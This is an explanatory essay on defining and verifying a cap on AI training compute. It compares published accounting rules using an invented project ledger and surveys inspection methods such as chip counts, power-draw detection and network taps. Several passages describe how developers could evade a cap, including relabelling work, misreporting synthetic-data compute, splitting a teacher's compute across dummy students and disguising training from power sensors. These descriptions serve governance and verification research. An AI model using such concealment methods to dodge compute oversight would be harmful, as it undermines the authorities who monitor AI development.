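# Defining capped training compute: comprehensive counts and verifiable counts

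## What a training-compute cap limits and why the definition is disputed

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. A cap of 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would prohibit any model that took more than that to produce.

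The definition of training compute matters because developers train each model in several stages, rather than in one uninterrupted run on one set of machines. They also use older models to generate training data for newer ones, and they discard a good deal of work along the way. Someone therefore has to decide which of this computation goes into the ledger, the itemised account that an authority adds up and compares with the cap. A comprehensive definition counts everything that contributed to the model, regardless of where or when the developer did it, while a verifiable definition counts only what an inspector can confirm without relying on the developer's word. The two counts differ because some of the work that makes a model capable leaves little evidence.

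### FLOP and the stages of training

FLOP here means a total number of operations, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so one H100 working for one hour (a chip-hour) can perform at most about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Real workloads fall short of the peak, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. The share of the peak they achieve is called utilization. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

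Most of the disputed items concern language models and related models. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest training run, the developer feeds the model a huge, varied body of text. The model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this process across trillions of fragments gives the model its general knowledge.

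Post-training covers any later training that changes the parameters. Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the result, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and a developer may generate a great many for every problem.

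Inference is running a finished or half-finished model to get outputs, without changing its parameters. A single request uses very little compute compared with a training run, though *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that inference for a popular service can add up to far more than the model's training did. Most of that inference serves customers and adds nothing to the next model, but inference is also used in training. A rollout is inference whose result the model then learns from. Synthetic data is training data that a developer produces by running a model, and distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), which is often larger. In all these cases the chips do much the same arithmetic as they would for a paying user, and the work is part of building a model only because the output is used for training.

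According to the same article, there is no agreed standard for measuring "training compute". Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and post-training, while the European Union's AI Act uses a cumulative count that includes fine-tuning and synthetic data. The article describes post-training as far less compute-intensive than pre-training, which would make the gap between the two counts fairly small. That description was fair for the chatbots of the early 2020s, but developers have since begun to put large amounts of computation into reinforcement learning, so a count that stops at pre-training now misses more than it used to.

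### Why computation stands in for capability

A cap on training compute is an indirect way to limit what a model can do. A regulator would rather limit capabilities directly, but *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that they become known only after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous model. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted an illustrative treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The treaty needed a quantity that an authority could define and enforce in advance, and a developer can accurately estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting it.

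The link between FLOP and capability rests on scaling laws, which relate the size of a training effort to the model's loss, its average prediction error on text it has not seen. As parameters, data and computation grow together, loss falls fairly smoothly. Usefulness and danger change less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steadier progress. They may well be right, but that gives a regulator little comfort, because only complete success matters in many tasks.

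Compute is also easier to regulate because it relies on physical hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that large-scale training needs big clusters of chips, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. States can also withhold chips more easily than algorithms, which anyone can copy. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so a control system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

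However, the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. MIRI cites an estimate that it falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. At a threefold rate, a 10^24 FLOP run two years from now would match a run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. That is more than twice what MIRI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier when it appeared in early 2025. MIRI therefore proposes setting the cap well below the current frontier and pairing it with restrictions on algorithmic research. It concedes that the number is still a gamble, since nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence would take.

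MIRI's reasons for using FLOP include that it roughly tracks capability and that outsiders can verify it. FLOP tracks capability best when the count includes synthetic data and reinforcement learning, because both are part of why the model is good, but outsiders can verify the count best when it covers only one large, conspicuous run. MIRI lists the technical ambiguities of FLOP accounting among the measure's limitations and says that the definition needs more work.

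### A cap and a reporting threshold

Most compute thresholds that have become law, or come close, impose duties rather than prohibit training. Under the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (which President Trump revoked), exceeding the threshold brought duties such as reporting and evaluating the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that thresholds should be used this way, to select models for closer scrutiny, with the substantive judgement made afterwards.

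MIRI's proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, obtain approval for them and accept monitoring. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would let people keep adapting existing models without rebuilding them.

A developer gains more from undercounting compute under a cap than under a reporting threshold. If a project slightly exceeds a reporting threshold, relabelling the excess as "data preparation" saves the company some paperwork and tests, which the authority may ask for anyway. If the project slightly exceeds a cap, the same relabelling determines whether the company may have the model at all. The more a frontier model is worth, the more effort developers will put into hiding work, renaming it or moving it to a stage that the count omits.

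Crude measurement also does less harm in a reporting threshold than in a cap. If a harmless model exceeds a reporting threshold, evaluations show that it is harmless and the developer faces no further burden, whereas a cap would prevent anyone from building it. If a dangerous model falls below a reporting threshold, the regulator can add a second criterion after learning of it. Under a cap, the model would already exist by then, which is what the cap was meant to prevent. A definition of training compute that is precise enough for disclosure may therefore be too loose for a cap.

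Compute limits can apply to a whole company instead of a single model. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, prefers to limit how much of its compute a company may devote to AI research and development. Lifland worries that if training runs are merely delayed, software improvements will accumulate in the meantime and capability will leap when the runs go ahead. This is a serious objection to relying on a training cap alone. But a limit on research and development would still face the problem of definition, because an auditor would have to decide which work counts as research and whether the company's labels are true.

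As of late 2026, caps on training computation have been proposed, but no treaty in force contains one. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that it would cover exchanging testing practices, keeping human judgement in command and opening a channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen, he said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). AI companies talk more readily about slowing development than about capping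 computation. The four biggest laboratories reportedly endorsed a slower pace in September (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026), and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed legislation to slow development on 30 November. Yet his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to a Chinese-language report by UA.News, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, he named a limit on computation for capability work as one option but preferred thresholds based on what models can do. The strictest bill before the US Congress is also based on capability. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, but its summary gives no figure in FLOP (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). In September the Los Angeles Times described the bill as unlikely to pass (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to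 ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

### Two ways to get the definition wrong

Suppose a rule counts only the final pre-training run. A developer near the cap can then use as much compute as it likes to have a strong teacher model write, grade and rewrite training text, and use the counted run to train a student model on that text. MIRI observes that better data often yields a more capable model for fewer FLOP, so the student may be as capable as a model whose training would have exceeded the cap. An inspector would still find every entry in the developer's compute ledger correct. This is the error of omission. If a rule leaves out an item that adds capability, developers will move work there. The problem probably grows over time, since capping one method gives developers a reason to research others.

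The harm from leaving some computation out of the count depends on how well it substitutes for the computation that is counted. If ten extra FLOP of data generation could replace one FLOP of pre-training, a developer with enough chips could still gain much more capability than the cap was meant to allow. The authority could leave data generation out with little harm if its benefits ran out after a modest amount. There is little evidence on this, and MIRI notes that researchers understand the relation between FLOP and capability somewhat well for pre-training, but much less well for post-training and inference.

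Counting all compute leads to the opposite error, because including an item that inspectors cannot check favours developers who misreport it. Suppose two developers under a comprehensive rule each use 20 percent of the cap to generate synthetic data in places where inspectors cannot see what the chips are doing. The first declares the full 20 percent and trains its model with the remaining 80 percent. The second declares only 5 percent and trains with 95 percent. Both declared totals equal the cap, and the inspectors, who can confirm only the training runs, cannot tell which declaration is false. Yet the second developer has used 115 percent of the cap and has the larger training run.

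Honest developers will notice when others underreport, and some will start to do the same. Between rival states, suspicion alone could have the same effect, because each government would have to assume that the other side's unverifiable entries are too low. The UN Scientific Advisory Board treats it as settled that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification.

Lifland describes two attacks on any scheme of this type. A company can persuade the auditors of a false account of what its visible chips are doing, or it can do the prohibited work on chips the auditors don't know about. Misreporting synthetic data is an example of the first. Secret chips defeat a broad definition as thoroughly as a narrow one, so rewording the rule doesn't help against them. A company can also shift work into an item the definition omits, which is neither of Lifland's attacks. Unlike the other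 two, this evasion requires no deception, so only the wording of the rule can prevent it.

A narrower definition of training compute gives developers less to gain by lying but more room to avoid the cap legally, and a broader definition does the reverse. This tradeoff varies with the kind of computation. A large pre-training run adds much capability and is hard to hide, whereas a brief fine-tuning job may add little and be easy to hide. It therefore makes more sense to decide how to treat each item separately than to argue over whether the whole definition should be broad or narrow. A drafter can have inspectors measure an item, accept the developer's declaration of it, estimate it by a formula from quantities that are easier to observe, or leave it out of the count, and a single rule can use all four methods.

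## Listing the computation that could count

A drafter who wants to treat each kind of computation separately first needs a list of the kinds, but published proposals differ on what it should include. Some count computation the developer used to train models years earlier, while others leave out part of the arithmetic in the final training run. For the same project, the broadest rule can give a total more than seven times that of the narrowest.

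### An invented project and its ledger

This example is invented, with round numbers to make the definitions easy to compare. A developer builds a language model with 100 billion parameters and pre-trains it on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. In units of 10^24 FLOP, fine-tuning takes another 0.06. In reinforcement learning, generating the rollouts takes 1 and adjusting the parameters takes 0.6. Some of the pre-training text came from a larger model, the teacher, and producing that text took 4. Training the teacher, which the developer had done earlier, took 36. Discarded experiments, such as small trial runs and a version of the model abandoned halfway, took 3.

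| Item | Computation (10^24 FLOP) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 6.06 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 0.6 | 6.66 |
| Rollouts | 1 | 7.66 |
| Synthetic-data generation | 4 | 11.66 |
| Discarded experiments | 3 | 14.66 |
| Training the teacher | 36 | 50.66 |

A rule that counts only parameter updates gives 6.66. Rollouts and data generation bring the total to 11.66, the discarded experiments to 14.66 and the teacher to 50.66. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, or 10 units, the developer may build the model if only parameter updates count, with a third of the allowance to spare. Any of the three larger totals makes the same model illegal. (MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid the project under every rule, since pre-training alone is six times that amount. The example uses a higher cap so that the definition decides the outcome.)

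The teacher alone exceeds the cap on any count, so the developer must have trained it before the cap took effect. This would be common, because when a cap below the frontier took effect, many of the strongest existing models would already be above it and available as teachers.

The invented developer uses just over a quarter as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, which is unremarkable. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for pre-training its base model. The invented developer's figure for synthetic data is high, at two thirds of pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that data generation for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about 25 percent of the pre-training budget, and describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case.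 At phi-4's ratio, the invented developer's data generation would take 1.5 instead of 4, and the total with rollouts would be 9.16, which is within the cap. The wider definition therefore changes the verdict for only some projects.

A real ledger would also have more entries. Developers train separate reward models to score rollouts, and may generate millions of responses for that training. They use models to filter raw text by quality. The developer of Kimi K2, a language model from China, used other models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Epoch AI points out that FLOP-counting rules capture little of this work. The example omits it to keep the arithmetic short, although some of these items may be large.

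### Rules that reach back to the teacher

The widest rule counts a model's entire causal history, meaning every computation that affected its parameters, directly or through other models. If one model wrote training text for a second, and the second wrote training text for a third, the third model's total includes the computation behind all three. The advantage of this rule is that developers can't lower the total by moving work elsewhere, because any computation that helps the model counts by definition.

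The rule needs a starting date, or the accounting never ends. A drafter could pick a day in 2021, before language models had put much text on the web, and exempt any data that provably existed by then. Developers would need a record of the computation behind all later data, which would be hard to get because a developer that collects web pages today can't tell which of them a model wrote, let alone how much computation went into that model. Applied strictly, the rule would limit developers to old text, or to new text with a record of origin that hardly anyone keeps. For the invented project, the rule gives a total of 50.66, plus whatever computation went into the teacher's own training data. The experiments also count toward the total if the team used their results to choose settings for the final run.

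In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (February 2025), Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose counting all the compute that a developer uses to develop a model, including services it buys and work it hands to partners. This defines the count by what the developer uses rather than by the model's ancestry. They expect developers to argue that a computation shouldn't count because it was unnecessary in theory, remote from the final run or off the path that led to the finished model, and they reject each argument. Some training methods, for instance, switch off parts of a network at random, so the chips spend time multiplying by zero. Those operations are unnecessary in theory, but the chips still perform them and the methods often improve the model. Preparing a dataset or training a teacher model happens away from the final run, yet the model's abilities depend on it. A team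 that trains several versions and keeps the best had to train the others to find out which was best.

Casper and colleagues count this much computation to stop developers from moving it into whatever the rule exempts. They do exempt resources that others give away openly, as well as work that serves only to reduce risks to society. If the invented developer had downloaded its teacher for free from another company, its total would fall from 50.66 to 14.66, although the student would be the same. A count this wide also gives developers a reason to use text written by people, which takes no FLOP. Partly for that reason, Casper and colleagues want a spending threshold alongside the compute threshold. They concede that some research will remain hard to assign to a model, as when a company develops a technique with no particular model in mind and later uses it in one.

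Casper and colleagues' main example of narrow accounting is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for the model. V3 had learned partly by distillation from R1, a DeepSeek model that was stronger at reasoning, much as the student learned from the teacher in the invented project. The $6 million included none of the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues infer from this omission that the true cost was much greater, but DeepSeek had not published what R1 cost, so nobody outside the company could say how large the gap was. Still, the case shows that a developer can publish a misleadingly low figure without lying. DeepSeek stated the cost of one part of the work, and many readers took it for the cost of the whole model. If a cap counted only the student's training, a developer could legally leave out the teacher's.

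*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AI that surpasses people across the board, also counts compute by causal history, but it limits how far back the count goes. The "compute causal graph" for a given model output contains every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed that output. The graph leaves out a computation only if there is a clear reason to believe that the output doesn't depend on it. When an input came from another AI model, the graph extends back through that model until it reaches a point where a human significantly changed the input. A model's training compute is the total for the graph behind it, including data preparation and fine-tuning.

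Aguirre offers this as a "ground truth" against which an authority could judge approximations, and in simple cases the approximation is easy. For a single network trained on human-made data, his total is the figure that developers customarily report. For a distilled model it includes the training of both the student and the teacher. He leaves out trial models that the developer discarded on the basis of human judgement. The invented project therefore comes to 47.66, which is everything except the experiments. (It would still be legal under the cap in his own example, 10^27 FLOP, which is about twenty times larger.)

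Both of the human exceptions in this definition are loose. If software compares a hundred trial runs and keeps the best one, the ninety-nine failures seem to count, because no human judgement has intervened. They don't count if an engineer looks at the same scores and picks the same winner. Looking at the scores takes almost no effort, so in practice developers could always remove their experiments from the total. The phrase about a significant human change matters even more. Completely rewriting a synthetic text presumably ends the chain and correcting a comma does not, but Aguirre gives no test for the cases in between. If enough human editing of the synthetic text breaks the link to the teacher, the invented project's total drops from 47.66 to 7.66, because it loses both the 4 for data generation and the 36 for the teacher.

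The European Commission already includes the original model's compute when a developer distils or quantizes a model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Quantization stores the parameters with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run. A smaller variant thus remains a general-purpose AI model in law if the larger model was one, so a company cannot escape its duties by shrinking the model. It is less clear that this rule would cover the invented student, a new model that learned from some of the teacher's text and a great deal of other text.

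### Rules that stay close to the training run

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act defines the computation that counts by its purpose, covering "activities and methods intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment". Almost anything a developer does before release could fit that phrase. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a test meant to be easier to apply. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state, and not otherwise. They mainly exclude computation used to produce data that a developer could reuse to train other models, because they regard such data as a transferable resource rather than an investment in one model.

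The question about the model's current state adds work that a count of parameter updates would miss. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, searching possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP. A rule limited to parameter updates would have omitted more than 99 percent of this work. Erben and colleagues count the search because the positions it produced suited the program's strength at that moment and would have been much less useful to a different model. The same reasoning covers rollouts in language-model training, so the invented project comes to 7.66.

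Applying the test to real language models requires fine distinctions. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model partly on pairs of good and bad answers. The developers collected prompts, had their own model and a pool of outside models answer them, used another strong model to grade the answers, and paired better answers with worse ones. They then recorded the probability their own model assigned to each answer and adjusted its parameters to favour the better ones. Erben and colleagues class the prompts, answers, grades and pairs as reusable, even the answers that the developers' own model wrote. They class only the recorded probabilities and the final adjustment as specific to the model.

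Reusability is a doubtful reason to exempt data generation under a cap, because the 4 units of data generation improved the invented model whether or not another developer could use the same text. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's computation if it had supplied probabilities for each token during training (soft labels) instead of finished text, so a developer could lower its total by having the teacher write documents. Under the example's cap of 10, omitting data generation makes an illegal model legal. The omission matters less for Erben and colleagues' purpose, since they want the EU to use its threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny.

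MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), counts only training runs. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based methods (which reduce error through small adjustments, as in ordinary training) or by other forms of search and learning. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play".

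This wording leaves it unclear whether rollouts count. It lists reinforcement learning as an example, and generating rollouts is part of reinforcement learning, so they could be part of the process that optimises the parameters. It also mentions self-play, which consists largely of generating games, and this supports counting them. But a developer could argue that only the updates optimise the parameters, treat rollouts as ordinary inference, and report 6.66 instead of 7.66. Excluding rollouts makes a small difference in the invented project, but it would omit nearly all the compute in a project with AlphaGo Zero's proportions.

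Synthetic data generation falls more clearly outside the definition. Scher and colleagues list data generation in their definition of "methods used to create frontier models", so they evidently had it in mind, but they don't list it among the processes whose FLOP are counted. Developers would have to give the authority access to all training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would therefore see the text a teacher model generated, but the computation used to generate it would not count toward the total.

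Discarded experiments raise a different difficulty because the draft caps each run rather than each model. An experiment that trains a small model is its own run. If the invented developer divided its 3 units of experiments into many small runs, none would come near the cap, and the draft does not require anyone to add them to the final model's total. Yet the definition also names "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the size of each adjustment, and a search trains many versions of a model to find good values. If the whole search is one run, a very large search could exceed the cap on its own, but it is unclear whether its computation also counts toward the resulting model. Even the figure of 6.66 assumes that an authority would add pre-training and post-training together, which is uncertain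 because the draft gives post-training a separate ceiling.

The narrowest proposal is the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. It leaves out some operations that take place during the final run. To train on a batch of text, software passes it forward through the network and stores the intermediate results, then works backward through them to find how each parameter should change. Storing all the results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some of them and recalculate them when needed. The *Issue Brief* excludes this recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable. The forward pass accounts for roughly a third of the arithmetic in training, so repeating all of it would raise the invented project's 6.66 to about 8.9.

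The Frontier Model Forum also excludes discarded versions and branches, arguing that information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". The final model's parameters don't contain that information, but the model is still better because the developer learned from the failures which settings to use. Casper and colleagues object to excluding either recomputation or discarded branches, since a developer could use these exclusions to hide a substantial part of its work from the regulator. Their objection seems weak for recomputation if the aim is to track capability, because repeating arithmetic adds none. It is stronger for discarded branches, because a company that can run thousands of uncounted experiments will probably find a better recipe for the counted run.

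The Frontier Model Forum's recommendations do not mention teachers or synthetic data, but one of their principles suggests leaving the teacher's compute out of the student's total. The Forum treats networks as a single model only if the developer trained them together, at least in part. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter are therefore two models with two totals, even if users only encounter them as one product. A student and a teacher that finished training long before would presumably also be two models. Whether rollouts count is as uncertain here as in MIRI's draft.

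The proposals also differ on the unit of measurement. Chips can calculate with longer or shorter numbers, and shorter ones are faster but less precise. The Frontier Model Forum counts every operation the same, whatever its precision. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as a full operation under both rules, but the treaty can count an operation on numbers longer than 16 bits as more than one.

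| Rule | Rollouts | Data generation | Discarded experiments | Teacher's training | Total for the invented project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole causal history | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they shaped the final run | Yes | 50.66 or more |
| Casper and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless openly available from others | 50.66, or 14.66 with an open teacher |
| Aguirre | Yes | Yes | No, if a human discarded them | Yes | 47.66 |
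| Erben and colleagues | Yes | No, if reusable | No | No | 7.66 |
| Scher and colleagues | Unclear | No | As separate runs | No | 6.66 or 7.66 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | Probably not | 6.66 or 7.66, without data generation |

The totals for the five published proposals fall into two clusters, one at or below 7.66 and the other at or above 14.66. A rule that counted the computation used to write synthetic data, but not the computation used to train the model that wrote it, would give 11.66. None of the five proposals uses this rule, although the AI Act comes close if read without the later guidelines on distillation.

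### One teacher, several students

A rule that counts teachers' computation has to handle teachers with more than one student. For example, Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. The computation behind a distilled model consists of training the teacher, producing the teacher's outputs and training the student. A developer trains the teacher only once, but has to train each student separately and often produces new outputs for each.

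Suppose the invented developer uses its teacher for three students, each with its own synthetic data and experiments. Each student's ledger comes to 50.66 units, so the three ledgers total 151.98. The developer performed only 79.98 units of computation, 14.66 for each student plus 36 for training the teacher. The ledgers total 72 units more because they count the teacher's training three times instead of once.

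Counting the teacher's compute three times, once for each student, is a mistake if the cap limits the compute that one company or country may use. If the cap limits the compute behind each model, the repetition does no harm, because nobody needs to add the models' totals together. The third student can also learn as much from the teacher as the first did, so there is no obvious reason to give it a lower total.

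Companies may still object to counting one training run three times, but dividing the teacher's 36 equally among the students would let a developer reduce every student's total by training more students. With three students, each would be assigned 12 and have a total of 26.66. Under a rule that counts only parameter updates and the teacher, a single student has a total of 42.66, which is above the cap of 10. With eleven students, each is assigned about 3.27 of the teacher's training and has a total of 9.93, which is legal. Ten of the eleven could be tiny models that nobody intends to use. Counting the whole teacher toward the first student also fails, because the developer can train a worthless first student and count none of the teacher's training toward later ones.

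Counting the teacher's full compute toward every student's total closes these gaps, but it effectively bans learning from models above the cap. The invented teacher's compute is 36, so any model that learns from it exceeds the cap of 10, however small the model is and however little of the teacher's text it was trained on. The authority then needs to know only whether the teacher contributed, not its exact size. A drafter who wants such a ban could write it directly. However, if a few of the teacher's sentences have reached the public web, a developer might include them by accident, and a strict rule would add 36 to its total. Counting in proportion to the amount of text avoids this, but it again allows the developer to spread a teacher's compute over many students.

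Double counting can also occur within a single tally, when a teacher model and its student share a base model. DeepSeek built the published version of R1, the teacher, on the pre-trained base of V3, the student. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20 percent of R1's compute, so the rest was mostly pre-training that the two models share. Adding R1's total to V3's would count that pre-training twice. R1 may therefore have added less to V3's true cost than Casper and colleagues suggest, although the $6 million would still exclude the experiments behind both models. Aguirre's graph avoids double counting because it is a set of computations, so each is included once no matter how many paths lead to it.

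Merged models pose a problem for a cap even when every computation is counted only once. In merging, a developer combines the parameters of separately trained models. Erben and colleagues point out that the compute of the originals adds up, while capability does not grow in proportion. Merging two versions of the invented model, at 6.66 each, would give a total of 13.32. The cap would forbid the merged model, although it might be only slightly better than either of the permitted models that went into it.

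Casper and colleagues mention regulating the developer or the "model family" instead of the single model. A ledger for the whole family would count the teacher once and give 79.98 for the three students. The cap would have to be higher, since it would cover several models, and the authority would need a rule for deciding which models belong to a family. Otherwise a company could keep each family's total low by declaring every new model the start of a new family. They raise the idea because closely related models usually behave alike, and they leave the practical rules to others.

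## Finding out what inspectors can confirm

The developer would supply most of the figures in a ledger and may gain by misstating them. Inspectors could independently check only some of these figures. They could start counting chips almost at once. They could probably also tell that a large training run had taken place, using sensors that researchers have so far tried mainly on single chips. But no existing instrument would show them whether a model generating text was answering customers or producing training data.

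*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), breaks verification into four questions. Did the developer's chips do what the developer declared? Did that work comply with the rules? Did the same chips do anything large that the developer left out? Does anyone have chips that the inspectors don't know about? A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so a scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check. A ledger's accuracy depends mainly on whether the developer's declaration is true and complete.

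Inspectors could draw on six kinds of evidence, from what they see on a walk through the building to signed records from inside the chips. More intrusive evidence generally lets them confirm more, but the methods for collecting it tend to be further from ready.

### Chip inventories and site visits

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that states could begin physical inspections immediately, whereas most other methods need years of research first. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. They would need access to the building but not to any code, data or models.

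Counting a site's chips gives inspectors an upper limit on the computation it can perform in a given period. Running at peak 16-bit speed for 90 days without a pause, 1,300 H100s would perform about 10^25 FLOP. Under a cap of that size, inspectors could clear a site with a few hundred chips by counting them, provided that the site works alone. At a site with 20,000 chips, the count would establish only that a violation is possible. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites may not work alone, because newer training methods let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large run together. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres as well.

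Inspectors would also have to keep the inventory up to date. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips already in use are harder to track, since inspectors would have to reconstruct where they went, and there are many of them. One estimate that Baker and colleagues cite put NVIDIA's H100 shipments at half a million in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024.

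### Power draw

Thousands of chips training one model work in sync. They calculate for most of each cycle and then exchange results, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Serving customers doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times. An inspector could look for the pattern with a meter on the building's power supply, without seeing anything confidential.

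*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tried this on simulated data centres. The beat of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. The paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a changing frequency. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

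They then simulated eight ways of concealing a run. The most effective one went undetected in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale training, concealment also increased the computation needed to reach the same loss by a factor of roughly 1.9 to 3.7.

These results are good for a cheap instrument, but they come from a simulated data centre. Other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. The simulation gives 90 percent of the computing power to one main job, and it runs a few small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background whether or not the main job is training. The method is therefore a test for a dominant training run. It would not help much in finding a short fine-tuning job that runs beside a large service for customers, and it does not measure the FLOP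 used by the runs it finds.

Sensors closer to the chip can do more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, during training and inference, and of 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier trained on some of the models then sorted recordings of other models into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise during the parameter update, when the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and its power draw briefly dips.

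Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. To imitate an inspector facing an unfamiliar trick, they tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the hardest. Adding a rule that searches for the dip raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a developer who used one would need many more chip-hours for the same result.

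A classifier of this kind needs examples of what is forbidden, and a state might invent a disguise that nobody has recorded. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses examples of declared work instead. An inspector records how a chip's current behaves during that work, such as serving a model or standing idle, and later looks for any departure from the recording. On one H200 running a small model, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training concealed in five different ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

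The method depends heavily on the first recording. Inspectors will notice if they forget to record a declared activity, because alarms will go off constantly. But if the operator runs some training during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test the monitor on work they know to be training, though Kimpson found a case in which a faulty monitor passed. He did not test an operator who keeps adjusting the concealment to beat the detector, as a state surely would.

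As of late 2026, inspectors have promising results from laboratory tests on single chips and from a simulation of a whole building. Baker and colleagues point out that accurate monitoring might require one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of sensors worldwide. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

### Network traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange enormous files of corrections to its parameters, while chips that serve a model mostly receive and send text. A network tap, a device on the cables between chips, could log a random sample of this traffic, and inspectors could check whether the sample fits the declared work.

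Taps need more access than power meters because they sit inside the cluster and copy the developer's data. The developer must leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. According to Baker and colleagues, tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced hardware, because the fastest links are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Taps further from the chips would be easier to fit but would cover less traffic. Suitable taps and methods for analysing their logs both still need research.

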